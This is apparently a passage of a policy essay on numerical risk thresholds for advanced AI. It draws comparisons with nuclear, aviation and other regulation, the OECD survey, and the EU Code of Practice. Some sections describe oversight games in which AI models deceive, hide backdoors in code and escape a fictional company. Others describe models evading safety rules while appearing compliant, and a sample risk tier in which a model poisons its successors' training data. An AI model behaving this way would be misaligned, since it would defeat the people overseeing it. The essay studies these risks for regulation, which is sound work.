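Bethe denied that there had ever been such a limit. He wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, and that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities" because it was impossible. He also told Horgan that Compton had never seen his calculations or Konopinski's better ones. Ball questions how much of the interview took place, because many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. Drawing on the memoir, Wiescher and Langanke say the two men at the lake decided more experiments were needed, and mention no numerical limit.

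Bethe may have been more certain in hindsight than he was at the time. Time reported that soon after the war he told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". Teller wrote to Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, because the physicists had been extrapolating further from known facts. Compton could therefore have had some small probability in mind, but the 1946 report does not give one. A safety factor compares energy lost with energy gained, and nobody can turn it into three chances in a million without also estimating how likely the theory is to be wrong.

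### The Compton constant

Engels and colleagues call the Compton story "apocryphal" but still use his name for the Compton constant, the probability that a powerful AI escapes human control. They focus mainly on its value for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They observe that aircraft and reactor regulators set numerical limits, and they want similar numbers for scalable oversight, in which trusted weaker AI systems supervise untrusted stronger ones.

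The paper models oversight as a game between a Guard, usually the weaker system, and a Houdini, which tries to get past it. Each AI model receives a rating in each role on the Elo scale, which chess players use. If the Houdini's rating is higher than the Guard's by some gap, the Guard's chance of winning is:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(gap/400))

With equal ratings the Guard wins half the time. With a gap of 400 points it wins one game in 11, or about 9%.

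The paper then relates skill at each game to general ability, measured by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. It models skill as flat until an AI is able enough to play at all, then rising steadily with ability, then flat again once no better play is possible. If ability helps the Guard more than the Houdini, oversight becomes easier as both improve. The opposite happened in one of the four games, which involved hiding faults in code.

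| Game | What the Houdini tries to do | What the Guard tries to do | Oversight succeeds when the AI is 400 points more able |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Pose as a villager while killing the others | Work out who the killer is and vote them out | 13.5% |
| Debate | Persuade a judge of an assigned answer | Judge which debater is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a fault in a working program | Find the fault | 10.0% |
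| Wargames | Win trust and escape from a fictional AI company | Stop the escape | 9.4% |

A judge who guessed at random would be right half the time in Debate, so the best result is barely better than chance.

These rates already assume the best number of intermediate overseers. Suppose an AI is 500 points more able than its overseer, the game gives the overseer a 200-point advantage over an equal, and ability helps both sides equally. In a single contest, the gap is 300 points and the overseer wins about 15% of the time. If the overseer first checks a model halfway between them, and that model then checks the strong AI, each contest has a gap of only 50 points and a success rate of 43%. Both checks have to succeed, so the overall rate is 18%. With three checks, each succeeds 55% of the time, but the overall rate falls to 16%.

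PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* reported that Tegmark's calculations put the danger from a highly advanced AI at 90%. This probably refers to failure rates like those Engels and colleagues found in Backdoor Code and Wargames. These rates are weak evidence about real systems because the models were instructed to deceive, and in Wargames another model decided whether the AI had escaped. In Backdoor Code, more able models were more likely to produce a program that worked, but no better at hiding working faults in it. Engels and colleagues call their work a small first step and say that estimating the real risk would require tests on more realistic forms of oversight.

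The constant also differs from a yearly limit because it measures risk per attempt at oversight, not per year. The paper therefore suggests a "control half-life", the time until the chance of having kept control falls to 50%. If one attempt took place each year and any failure were permanent, a constant of 90% would give a half-life of under four months, 10% would give about six and a half years, and Compton's three in a million would give about 231,000 years.

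In May 2025 Tegmark asked the companies trying to build superintelligence to calculate the constant themselves, according to *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, a newspaper article copied on News Sniffer. He said that "we feel good about it" was not enough, and he thought a figure agreed on by several companies would create political pressure for safety rules. The paper does not say how high the constant may be before a company must stop.

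### Russell's meltdown comparison

Russell wants developers to prove, before releasing a system, that the risk of losing control of it is below a fixed limit. Two published versions of his argument use different numbers.

| | Accepted yearly chance of a meltdown | Acceptable yearly chance of extinction | How far AI exceeds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025) | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion | 100,000 to a million times |
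| Koch, in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 million | 10 million times |

Shortform's *The Man Who Wrote the Book on AI* (2025), a summary of a December 2025 podcast interview with Russell, also gives one in 100 million a year.

The two meltdown figures are 100 and 1,000 times stricter than the NRC's figure for core damage, one in 10,000 per reactor-year. One in a million matches the NRC's abandoned 1986 figure for a large release. Designers of some recent reactors have also calculated core damage frequencies below one in a million, so Russell may be describing the best modern designs. If each of the world's roughly 440 reactors had a one-in-ten-million yearly chance of melting down, there would be one meltdown about every 23,000 years on average, but five reactors have melted down since 1979, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima.

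The two gaps differ mainly because of the time period. Koch reports that some chief executives put the risk of extinction near one in ten, which is 10 million times one in 100 million. But the limit is per year, and the 10% has no stated period. Spread evenly over a century, a 10% risk is about 0.1% a year. That is 100,000 times one in 100 million and a million times one in a billion. The latter matches the smaller gap, though Russell may not have worked it out this way.

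A post on an internet forum makes the same argument with more precedents. It collects limits for buildings, bridges, dams, aircraft, rocket launches and chemicals that cause cancer, and converts them to a single logarithmic scale. It includes the Citicorp Center, a New York skyscraper whose one-in-16 yearly chance of collapse people had found unacceptable. The writer concludes that many people are too comfortable with odds of human extinction far higher than the limits on risks to individuals. However, the scale doesn't show the period each probability covers. The post's own figures for American bridges allow a failure chance of about one in 4,300 over 75 years, or one in 320,000 per year, and these look quite different on the scale although they describe the same risk. The writer also does not want regulators to demand "fake low probabilities backed up by clever experiments", which is a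 sensible concern about any rule of this kind.

### From a local accident to everyone

After a reactor accident, most of the world is unharmed and can help, learn from the accident and change the rules. Extinction would leave no one to do this, so a limit for one is a poor guide to the right limit for the other. Russell accounts for the difference by making his extinction limit 10 to 100 times stricter than his meltdown figure, but the published versions don't explain why that is the right adjustment.

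The limit on extinction risk implied by the British criteria depends heavily on the method used. If AI had a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing everyone, each person's risk would be at HSE's boundary for broadly acceptable risk. But if HSE's limit of one in 5,000 a year for an accident that kills 50 people is tightened in proportion to the number of deaths, it becomes one in 800 billion a year for 8 billion deaths. That is 800,000 times stricter than the first figure, and Russell's limit falls between the two. Neither method counts the people who would never be born.

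This uncertainty weakens Russell's number more than his conclusion. A 0.1% yearly risk of death is ten times HSE's upper limit for members of the public. Anyone who accepts the executives' estimates and the British limits would have to call the risk intolerable, however they extended the limits to extinction. The remaining objection is that the estimates are guesses. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports figures as high as 99.99%, from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, thinks doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Some estimates are for extinction and others are for the loss of human control.

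Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, argues for caution without borrowing a limit from any industry. He imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing the passenger and two close relatives. Any sane passenger would refuse. The benefit in this example is trivial, and people who expect AI to cure diseases would instead compare developing it to surgery, where patients accept risks of 1%. But surgical patients consent to the risk, and nobody has asked the rest of the world to consent to the risk from AI.

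### Estimates without component data

The reactor industry has records of failed parts, and nobody has comparable data on the ways people could lose control of an AI system. The oversight games are an attempt to produce such data, but Engels and colleagues warn that successive checks may not be independent in practice, the same problem that undermines redundant flight software.

The Trinity physicists also had little data, but they reached a conclusion without needing a probability. They assumed the worst plausible value for everything they didn't know and showed that the fire would still go out. A developer could try the same approach with AI by assuming that a model will try to escape and showing that it could not succeed. This is a better use of the precedent than citing Compton's disputed number. It is much harder for AI, though, because the physicists could rely on well-understood laws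 about how nuclei repel each other and how hot matter loses energy, while no comparable law limits what a more capable system might come up with.

Russell responds to the lack of data by arguing that the burden of proof belongs to the developer, as it does for a company that wants to open a nuclear plant. A developer that cannot show that the risk is below the limit may not deploy the system. With present methods, a limit of one in 100 million would therefore amount to a ban on superintelligence. Russell seems willing to accept a ban, since in October 2025 he joined about 800 people in signing a letter that called for one.

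## The Paris summit workshop of 2025 and its warning about the analogy

Before Russell published his figures for extinction risk, he was co-chairing an expert group on AI at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. Ministers at the Seoul summit of May 2024 had agreed to help identify thresholds for severe AI risks, and hoped to have proposals before the Paris summit of February 2025. Two months after Seoul, the group's co-chairs opened the OECD's *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*. The notice said that 27 countries had committed to "setting" thresholds, which was more than the ministers had promised.

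### What the experts told the OECD

The consultation ran from 26 July to 1 October 2024 and had 45 participants. Its six open questions covered useful publications, thresholds based on computing power, other kinds of threshold, and what to require of systems that exceed a threshold, but none mentioned other industries.

In September and October the OECD also invited 379 experts, most of them from its own network, to rate 98 statements in a survey. The 166 who took part came in roughly equal shares from universities, government, business and civil society. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) published the results the following August in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. Of the 54 respondents who agreed to be named, none listed a nuclear, aviation or chemicals regulator as an employer, so the results mostly reflect AI specialists' views of other industries' limits.

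The table gives average agreement with some of the statements, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| There should be a threshold above which risk is unacceptable | 1.25 |
| There should be a threshold below which risk is broadly acceptable | 0.91 |
| Between the two, companies should reduce risk until the cost is grossly disproportionate | 0.90 |
| Other industries' thresholds might not be applicable to AI | 0.82 |
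| Risk thresholds should be based on expert opinion | 0.63 |
| Risk thresholds should be based on those of other industries, adapted to AI | 0.61 |
| Risk thresholds should be based on cost-benefit analysis | 0.59 |
| Risk thresholds should be based on the risks people accept in everyday life | −0.02 |

A respondent could agree with both statements about other industries without contradiction, because one was about adapting the limits and the other said only that they might not apply. Schuett and colleagues summarise the second result as a warning that the older standards are "insufficient", which is stronger than the statement the respondents rated.

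Respondents preferred the structure of the British doctrine to any of the proposed numbers. The top three rows are HSE's three bands, including the test of gross disproportion. But the average response was neutral (0.02) on whether there should be two tiers of threshold, one at each end of the middle band. Some respondents may have taken that statement to rule out further tiers. The bottom row is Starr's 1969 method, which infers acceptable risk from how people already behave. The response to it was also neutral.

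The survey was not independent of the GovAI proposal, because Schuett had co-written the proposal and the project drew on papers by partners who included GovAI's researchers. Consultation participants also recommended *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* more often than any other publication. Much of the discussion of nuclear and aviation limits therefore probably comes from one review. When participants suggested established rules themselves, they named European data protection law and the American law on health records, neither of which sets a tolerable probability of harm.

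Company respondents were also less supportive of GovAI's main idea, basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds. On average they were neutral (−0.08), while everybody else leaned in favour (0.70).

Neither exercise directly addressed whether thresholds suit AI. Members of the expert group raised that question in November 2024, according to a meeting summary from the OECD (2025). They thought a threshold made sense where risk rises sharply beyond some value, as with speed limits, but perhaps not elsewhere. Some also wanted to separate the tolerated level of risk, which is a value judgement, from the method of measuring risk, which evidence can improve.

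### "Beware the analogy"

At the Paris summit, the OECD and Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) brought together people who had set limits in the nuclear and aviation industries and people trying to set them for AI. The AI participants came from Google DeepMind, Meta, the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body for AI safety), the testing non-profit Humane Intelligence, SaferAI and the EU AI Office. The published account does not attribute points to individuals.

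Under the heading "Beware the analogy", it contrasts the precise probabilities of nuclear power and aviation with the difficulty of setting similar ones for AI, for two reasons:

- Frontier models are new by definition and keep changing, and there are few past incidents to learn from.
- Frontier models are general-purpose, so it is hard to foresee how they might cause harm.

Some participants pushed back, because nuclear power was itself still new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

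Participants also warned against holding every danger to the same standard when the evidence differs, since cybercrime is an established problem and the loss of control over autonomous AI is not. The lack of data is therefore less of an obstacle for some thresholds than for others. The participants added that expressing a limit as a number can hide the value judgement behind it.

### How much nuclear regulators knew

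The reply about nuclear power is right about the accident record. In 1973, when staff of the Atomic Energy Commission suggested a limit of one serious accident per million reactor-years, nobody had the data to check it. By 1975, American commercial reactors had run for only about 200 reactor-years, and none of the standard water-cooled type had melted down. By a common statistical rule, seeing no accidents in 200 reactor-years shows with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3 in 200, or 1.5% per reactor per year. That is 15,000 times the suggested limit.

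By 1975 the engineers did have a model. That year's federal reactor safety study worked out the chains of events that could lead to a core melt and estimated the probability of each step. For example, if a large pipe breaks once in 10,000 reactor-years and the emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, that chain leads to a melt once in a million reactor-years. Engineers can make this estimate without anyone having seen a melt. The inputs came largely from records of pumps, valves and pipes, some of them in other industries.

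The study covered two plants in detail and estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. Critics soon challenged its estimates. In 1978 a review commissioned by the NRC supported the method but found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary.

The Three Mile Island accident followed two months later. American reactors had run for only a few hundred reactor-years by then, so if the estimate of one in 20,000 was right, the chance of a melt that early was no more than a few per cent. The accident still helped the modellers because, as Touzet and colleagues recount, it came from a chain of equipment failures and human errors. The newer method could represent such chains, which the older method of checking a few fixed accidents had struggled to predict. The NRC adopted its final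 safety goals in 1986, four years before it completed a more thorough study of five plants.

Nuclear regulators proposed numerical limits with almost no accident data, and adopted them while the estimates were still in dispute. So a shortage of past incidents can't by itself rule out thresholds for AI.

The reply is less convincing about what regulators could rely on in place of incidents. Engineers choose a reactor's parts and can count each part's failures, and the reactor obeys well-understood physical laws. A plant also runs for decades, so a risk study stays useful for years, whereas an AI company may replace a model within months. Even so, the NRC kept its numbers out of licensing because the estimates were so uncertain. The nuclear example is a good argument for discussing AI thresholds early, but a poor one for immediately using them to decide whether a company may release a model.

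It also doesn't answer the objection about generality. Almost everything reactor regulators fear involves the escape of radioactive material, so risk modelers know where each chain of events ends. The same AI model might help someone launch a cyberattack, make a pathogen or commit fraud, and each would need its own risk model.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Two studies compared AI with other industries in more detail. Behrens and Özcan wrote *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* for the International Center for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank since renamed the Centre for Future Generations (CFG). They chose nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation because each can harm the public, some accidents cross borders, and all four have well-developed systems for assessing risk. They described each industry's rules in three jurisdictions and compared them with what AI companies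 had published by October 2024.

The main finding is that AI companies define acceptable risk for themselves and have no duty to demonstrate safety before release. In all four of the other industries, a public body defines acceptable risk, and the company must show that its product meets the definition. The AI companies' definitions also vary. On this reading of them, Anthropic would stop developing a model that could help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, but OpenAI would stop only its release.

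The contrast is real, but the choice of industries exaggerates it. Behrens and Özcan looked only at industries with mature regulation, so they were bound to find regulators in charge. By their own account, regulators often took charge late. The United States passed a law on the safety of federal dams in 1978, after several had failed, and modern drug regulation followed the thalidomide scandal.

They are less reliable on the limits themselves. They write that the NRC requires operators to keep the risk of a large radioactive release below 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year, but the NRC abandoned that figure. Its staff now use 10⁻⁵, which is ten times looser and is not a general licence requirement. The mistake does not affect the point about roles, but a drafter who copied the number would adopt a limit that American regulators had found unworkable.

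Medicines provide a better answer to the objection about novelty than nuclear power does, although Behrens and Özcan do not use them that way. Every new drug starts without a safety record, so regulators require trials before sale and monitoring afterwards, and they can withdraw approval if the evidence changes. They weigh each drug's risks against its benefits to patients rather than applying one limit on side effects to all drugs, so they may accept a dangerous treatment for a fatal disease.

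This approach runs into the problem of generality too, because regulators approve a drug for stated conditions and a chatbot has no fixed list of uses. The people at risk also differ, since a patient who bears a drug's side effects also receives its benefit, whereas the victims of an AI-assisted attack may never have used the model.

### Proofs and probabilities

Touzet and colleagues reviewed the literature on five industries for their December 2025 paper on risk modelling. They found that all five combine probability estimates with fixed tests, in proportions that vary by industry. A system passes or fails a fixed test no matter how unlikely the test conditions are.

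| Industry | Fixed requirements | Use of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | The reactor must survive listed accidents, such as a sudden loss of coolant combined with the worst single failure of a safety system | Frequency of core damage, of a release and of harm to the public |
| Aviation | The aircraft must be able to climb after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off | Grading hazards by likelihood and severity |
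| Cybersecurity | Scores for the severity of known weaknesses | Simulated financial losses |
| Finance | Banks must withstand a set scenario, such as a severe recession | Estimates of likely losses |
| Submarines (US Navy) | Verified evidence that the hull stays watertight | Only for new hazards, such as lithium-ion batteries |

Touzet and colleagues want a similar mix for AI, with proof of safety for the gravest risks. Their evidence is thinnest in cybersecurity, which is probably the closest of the five industries to AI. Attackers adapt, victims often keep quiet about breaches, and past data quickly goes out of date. A severity score helps a company decide what to repair first, but it doesn't guarantee safety. So in the industry whose hazard is most like AI misuse, the comparison did not find the kind of proof that Touzet and colleagues want.

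The submarine programme complicates the novelty objection. Its engineers estimate probabilities for new technology because no tested evidence exists yet. When lithium-ion batteries were introduced, for example, they estimated the likelihood of various fires to help improve the design. The Navy does not accept probabilities as grounds for certifying a submarine, because nobody can verify them.

Banks often state the loss they should not exceed on 95% of days, but that figure doesn't measure how much they could lose on the other 5%. Two banks could both report $1 million, while one loses an average of $2 million on its worst days and the other $200 million. Regulators therefore also look at the average loss on the worst days, much as an F–N curve distinguishes one large accident from many small ones. Even so, banks were already using such risk models before the 2008 crisis, which Behrens and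 Özcan cite as a warning against letting an industry assess its own risks.

The fixed tests are the hardest part to transfer. Nuclear engineers can draw up a list of serious accidents and show that a plant survives each. Touzet and colleagues give three reasons why AI developers cannot do this at present:

- A general-purpose model can behave in so many ways, and gain such unexpected abilities, that no list of accidents would be complete.
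- A model may find a way around a safety rule while appearing to follow it, so even a well-drawn boundary may not hold.
- Nobody can safely stage some of the worst outcomes, such as a permanent loss of control, to see whether the safeguards work.

The first reason restates the workshop's objection about generality more precisely. The second has no equivalent in a reactor, because a reactor does not try to get around the rules.

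### No common threshold

Before the Paris summit, CFG's *AI risk thresholds* urged governments to set interim thresholds without waiting for better science. It proposed qualitative thresholds based on model abilities such as helping to make biological agents, self-replicating and rewriting the model's own code, together with a limit on training computation. It noted that experts in radiology and food safety already set provisional limits by consensus where experiments are scarce. This is a reasonable reply to the lack of data, though consensus is harder to reach when experts disagree about whether the danger exists.

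Governments did not take up the proposal. The Paris summit's closing statement, which the United States and Britain declined to sign, contained no thresholds. The OECD group had considered a project for 2025 to take stock of "red lines" in high-risk industries, but in discussion it settled on scenarios of how AI might develop.

The summit in New Delhi in February 2026 did not produce a common threshold either. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific review led by Yoshua Bengio, was unlikely to set one because it is meant to give governments evidence and leave policy decisions to them. As of November 2026, no group of governments appears to have agreed on the probability of an AI catastrophe at which a company must stop.

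The closest thing to a shared number is a threshold for training computation, which is 10²⁵ operations in the EU's AI Act and 10²⁶ in California. Computation also does not measure risk directly, and respondents to the OECD survey agreed strongly (1.20) that computing power alone should not determine whether a system's risk is unacceptable.

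## Risk acceptance criteria in the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The governments that met in Paris and New Delhi did not agree on a common threshold, but the European Union's AI Act had been in force since August 2024. Article 55 of the Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks". These risks are specific to the most advanced capabilities, and their effects can spread widely through products that other companies build on the models. The article doesn't set a limit on the risk that may remain after mitigation.

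The Code of Practice was meant to fill in such details. It is voluntary. Providers that sign can use it to show compliance with the Act, and those that don't must show compliance another way. The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, including Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the GovAI proposal on risk thresholds. They published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text on 10 July 2025. Over those eight months, they made the Code stricter about when a company must stop but gave companies more freedom to decide what level of risk is unacceptable.

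### Three drafts and a final text

The first draft spread its requirements on risk tiers over several measures, and some respondents found the structure unclear. It also required companies to send the regulator a safety report that matched the one they had used internally to decide on a release. Respondents objected that company lawyers might then insist on approving any research into systemic risks before it began. The drafters removed that rule and asked only for the reasoning behind the release decision.

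The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024), which the European Commission published on 19 December 2024, put the risk tiers in a single measure. Under this measure, providers would have defined, for every systemic risk they identified, at least one tier at which the risk "would be considered unacceptable". Where possible, all signatories would have used a "fixed and comparable scale". They would also have followed any guidance from the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, including guidance on the unacceptable level itself. The AI Office could therefore have set the limit later without rewriting the Code.

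The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped the common scale on the grounds that it contradicted the freedom signatories had been given to define tiers in different ways. This is a little circular, since the draft could have narrowed that freedom instead.

| | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks that need tiers | Every identified risk | A selected list | Four specified risks; other criteria allowed elsewhere if tiers are unsuitable |
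| Tier that must exist | One where risk is "considered unacceptable" | An "unacceptable systemic risk tier" | One "that has not been reached by the model" |
| Common scale | "Fixed and comparable", where possible | None | None |
| Safety margin | "Considerable" | "Sufficiently wide" | "Appropriate" |
| Role of the comparison | Basis for assessing risk and choosing safeguards | "To inform the decision" to proceed | The company will "only proceed" if the risk is acceptable |
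| Risk below the limit | Mitigate it "appropriately" | "Further reduce" it "as appropriate" | No separate duty |

The last two rows matter most. Both drafts asked companies to describe the conditions under which they would not proceed, much as the Seoul commitments had asked them to set and explain their own thresholds. The final text sets the rule itself, allowing a signatory to continue developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Koessler and colleagues had wanted risk thresholds to inform such decisions without determining them. The March wording was close to that, but the July wording goes further.

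The drafters removed the duty to keep reducing a risk that was already under the limit. That duty was the closest the Code came to the British ALARP duty, although it had no test of gross disproportion. Under the final text, a company meets the commitment once its safety mitigations make the risks acceptable. A recital says that appropriate measures will often mean using at least the state of the art. This might lead a company to install a cheap new filter even when its risks are already acceptable, but it is a weaker reason to do so than the earlier wording gave.

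The third draft also included two sample tiers, which the drafters said they did not endorse. In one, a model could fully automate cyberattacks on the scale of a well-resourced state agency, at no more than the cost of human experts. A company would need very strong security before its model reached that tier, but according to the example, such security did not yet exist. In the other, which no model should ever reach, a model sabotages its successors by poisoning their training data and planting backdoors in the code that runs them.

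The sabotage tier describes something a model has already done, so a company could confirm that a model had reached it only after the sabotage had begun. The final text requires tiers to be measurable and defined in terms of capabilities. A company may also use a model's propensities (its tendencies to behave in certain ways), risk estimates or other measures, but not in place of capabilities.

### The final procedure

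Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, set out the following steps:

1. **Identify the risks.** The company lists the systemic risks that its model could pose and writes scenarios for each. The list must include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.
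2. **Analyse and estimate them.** The company tests the model, studies past incidents and models how each harm could come about. It then estimates the probability and severity of the harm.
3. **Compare the results with its own criteria.** The company applies its tiers, adds a safety margin, and determines whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.
4. **Proceed, or mitigate and start again.** If the risks are not acceptable, or soon won't be, the company withholds, restricts or recalls the model as necessary, adds safeguards, and goes back to the first step.

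A company must complete this cycle before it puts a model on the market, and repeat it when important circumstances change. In between, it runs lighter tests at points chosen in advance, such as after a certain amount of training. Before release, it sends the AI Office a report justifying its conclusion, including the margins it used and the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The report is somewhat like a safety case.

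Step 2 requires the company to estimate a probability but lets it do so in words. The Code's examples include a score such as "moderate" or "critical" and a matrix entry that pairs "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high". Its numerical example contains only placeholders, "X-Y%" by "X-Y EUR damage". The March draft would have required numbers "where possible and appropriate".

Letting companies rate risks in words makes it hard to judge the overall risk in step 3. If a company put the yearly chance of each of the four specified harms at 1%, and they were independent, the chance of at least one in a year would be 3.9%, and the company could judge whether that was acceptable. If it rated all four "unlikely", it could not tell whether the combination was still unlikely.

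### One tier, worked through

The Code lets providers define the tiers, so the figures in this example are invented. A company measures its models' hacking ability by the share of 50 simulated break-ins to company networks that a model completes without human help.

| Tier | Break-ins completed | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 20% | Ordinary rules of use |
| 2 | 20% to under 50% | Filters on requests and monitoring of accounts |
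| 3 | 50% or more | Safeguards that stop at least 90% of attempts to misuse the model |

A new model completes 21 break-ins, or 42%, which puts it in Tier 2. As a margin, the company adds 5 points because outside testers with better tools got that much more out of its last model than its own staff had, and another 6 because its models have typically improved that much in the year after release as users found better ways to run them. The company therefore treats the score as 53% and the model as Tier 3.

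The company's testers find that the safeguards stop 95% of attempts at misuse. With the previous model, real attackers got through three times as often as testers had. The company therefore assumes that 15% of real attempts would succeed and the safeguards would stop only 85%, so the model fails the condition. The company strengthens its filters until they stop 98% of the testers' attempts. Tripling the remaining 2% gives 6%, so the company assumes that the safeguards would stop 94% of real attempts. It assesses the risks again, finds them acceptable, and releases the model.

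The company also has to define a Tier 4, because the Code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached. Anthropic had made a similar promise about its safety levels but withdrew it in March 2025. Under the Code, a company must always have a next tier defined, but it does not have to commit to never entering any tier.

A competitor could set its Tier 3 boundary at 70%. An identical model with the same margin would then be in Tier 2, and the competitor could release it with the weaker safeguards. Both companies could be following the Code if each could justify its boundary. The common scale of December 2024 might have prevented this.

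A company can skip some of the Code's requirements for a model that it shows to be "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". For example, it need not give outside evaluators the usual access after release. The new model must score no higher than the reference on simple benchmarks, though companies may disregard small gains that don't materially increase the risk, and it must raise no materially different scenarios of harm. A model that was on the market before the Code appeared can serve as a reference if the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. Any other reference model must have been through the full procedure, which limits how far small gains can build up from one model to the next.

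EU railway law contains a similar rule, though the Code doesn't refer to it. Under a 2013 regulation, an engineer can show that a risk is acceptable by following recognised codes of practice, comparing the system with a similar "reference system" already in use, or estimating the risk explicitly. Since 2015, the regulation has included numbers for the third method. If a technical failure could lead directly to a catastrophic accident, its risk needs no further reduction as long as the failure happens no more than once in a billion operating hours. European law can therefore set a common numerical limit, at least for a technology whose functions engineers can list and whose failures they can count.

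### Sentences from ISO 31000

The Code's second to sixth commitments take their order from general risk management. Under ISO 31000, the international standard on the subject, organisations identify risks, analyse them, evaluate the results against criteria chosen beforehand, and then treat the risks that need it.

In a note on the changes in the second draft, the drafters wrote that their primary goal for these commitments was to align them with "existing standards in risk management". They didn't name a standard, but the draft's wording closely follows the 2018 edition of ISO 31000, which calls for risk assessment to proceed "systematically, iteratively and collaboratively" and to use "the best available information, supplemented by further enquiry as necessary". The draft uses the same three adverbs in the same order, followed by the same phrase about information with three words inserted.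 Its sentence on qualitative and quantitative techniques also matches the standard's almost word for word. The drafters must have worked from ISO 31000 or from something that copied it.

In March 2025 the drafters renamed "risk evaluation" as "systemic risk acceptance determination", and by July they had removed the sentences copied from the standard. One definition in the final text's glossary still resembles the standard's. It describes systemic risk management as "coordinated processes and measures to direct an organisation", while the standard's definition begins "coordinated activities to direct and control an organization".

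The drafters also kept ISO 31000's assumption that an organisation chooses its own risk criteria. This is reasonable in the standard, which defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. A company that gambles on exchange rates, for example, risks its own money. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, and the people harmed by a cyberattack or a pathogen would mostly have no connection to the company. HSE's doctrine started from the principle that people who bear a risk should have a say in whether it is tolerable. ISO 31000 advises organisations to consult the people affected, but leaves the decision with the organisation.

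A companion standard, ISO/IEC 31010, catalogues techniques for assessing risk, including risk matrices, F–N curves and ALARP. The Code gives the risk matrix as an example but does not mention F–N curves or ALARP, which are used to judge whether a risk is acceptable. Matrices are so common across industries that their appearance in the Code is no evidence that the drafters consulted the standard.

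### "Acceptable" in European product law

The Code requires a company to show that "each identified systemic risk" and "the overall systemic risk" are acceptable. Article 55 of the AI Act does not use the word "acceptable", but Article 9 sets a similar requirement for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Their providers must manage risks until the remaining risk from each hazard, "as well as the overall residual risk", is judged acceptable. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices has nearly the same wording as Article 9.

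The Code's commitment on risk acceptance resembles Article 9 of the AI Act, but the Code gives only Article 55(1) as its legal basis, and Article 9 does not apply to general-purpose models as such. The resemblance is probably not a coincidence, since the drafters described the AI Act's provisions as their principal guide.

Unlike the Code, the medical device rules require a manufacturer to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk, and to weigh the remaining risk against the benefit to the patient. For all but the least risky devices, an independent body also checks the manufacturer's work before sale. The Code includes some outside evaluation, but the company decides whether the risk is acceptable and doesn't need the AI Office's approval to release a model.

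Article 9 is more quantitative than the Code in that it requires companies to test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to the system's purpose. A company can set such a threshold for software that sorts job applications, because it knows what counts as an error. A general-purpose model has no single purpose to test against, which was the Paris workshop's objection about generality.

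### Margins and precaution

Engineers add safety margins because calculations can be wrong and materials vary. US rules, for example, limit a reactor's fuel cladding to 2,200°F during a loss of coolant. If a cautious calculation predicts a peak of 1,900°F, the margin is 300°F. This margin has a clear meaning because the regulator fixes the limit.

Under the Code, the company sets both the boundary and the margin, so neither alone shows how cautious the company is. With a boundary at 50% and a margin of 11 points, the company in the example puts a model in Tier 3 once the model scores 39%. If the company raised the boundary to 61% and doubled the margin to 22 points, a model would still enter Tier 3 at 39%.

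The requirements for the safety margin became more specific between drafts, even as the adjective describing it weakened. The December draft required the margin to account for tests that failed to bring out a model's full abilities, improvements after release, and general uncertainty about the evidence. The July version also required companies to consider how accurate similar assessments had been and whether people might get around, switch off or subvert their safeguards. These are the main ways a test result can understate a model's danger. No draft attributes the idea to a particular industry, and Anthropic and the Berkeley researchers had already used buffers of this kind for AI.

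The precautionary principle is the only one of these ideas whose source is explicitly named in a draft. A recital in the second draft cites Article 191 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which makes precaution a basis of environmental policy. The final text keeps the recital but drops the treaty reference. In the recital, signatories recognise the principle's importance where scientific data do not allow a complete assessment.

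The only conclusion in the Code's recital on the precautionary principle is that companies should take account of current trends in research and adoption when they identify risks. The recital contains no instruction to accept less risk when the evidence is poor, although the safety margin partly serves that purpose. In its 2000 guidance on the principle, the Commission called judging the acceptable level of risk for society "an eminently political responsibility", but under the Code a company makes that judgement first.

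### What respondents wanted

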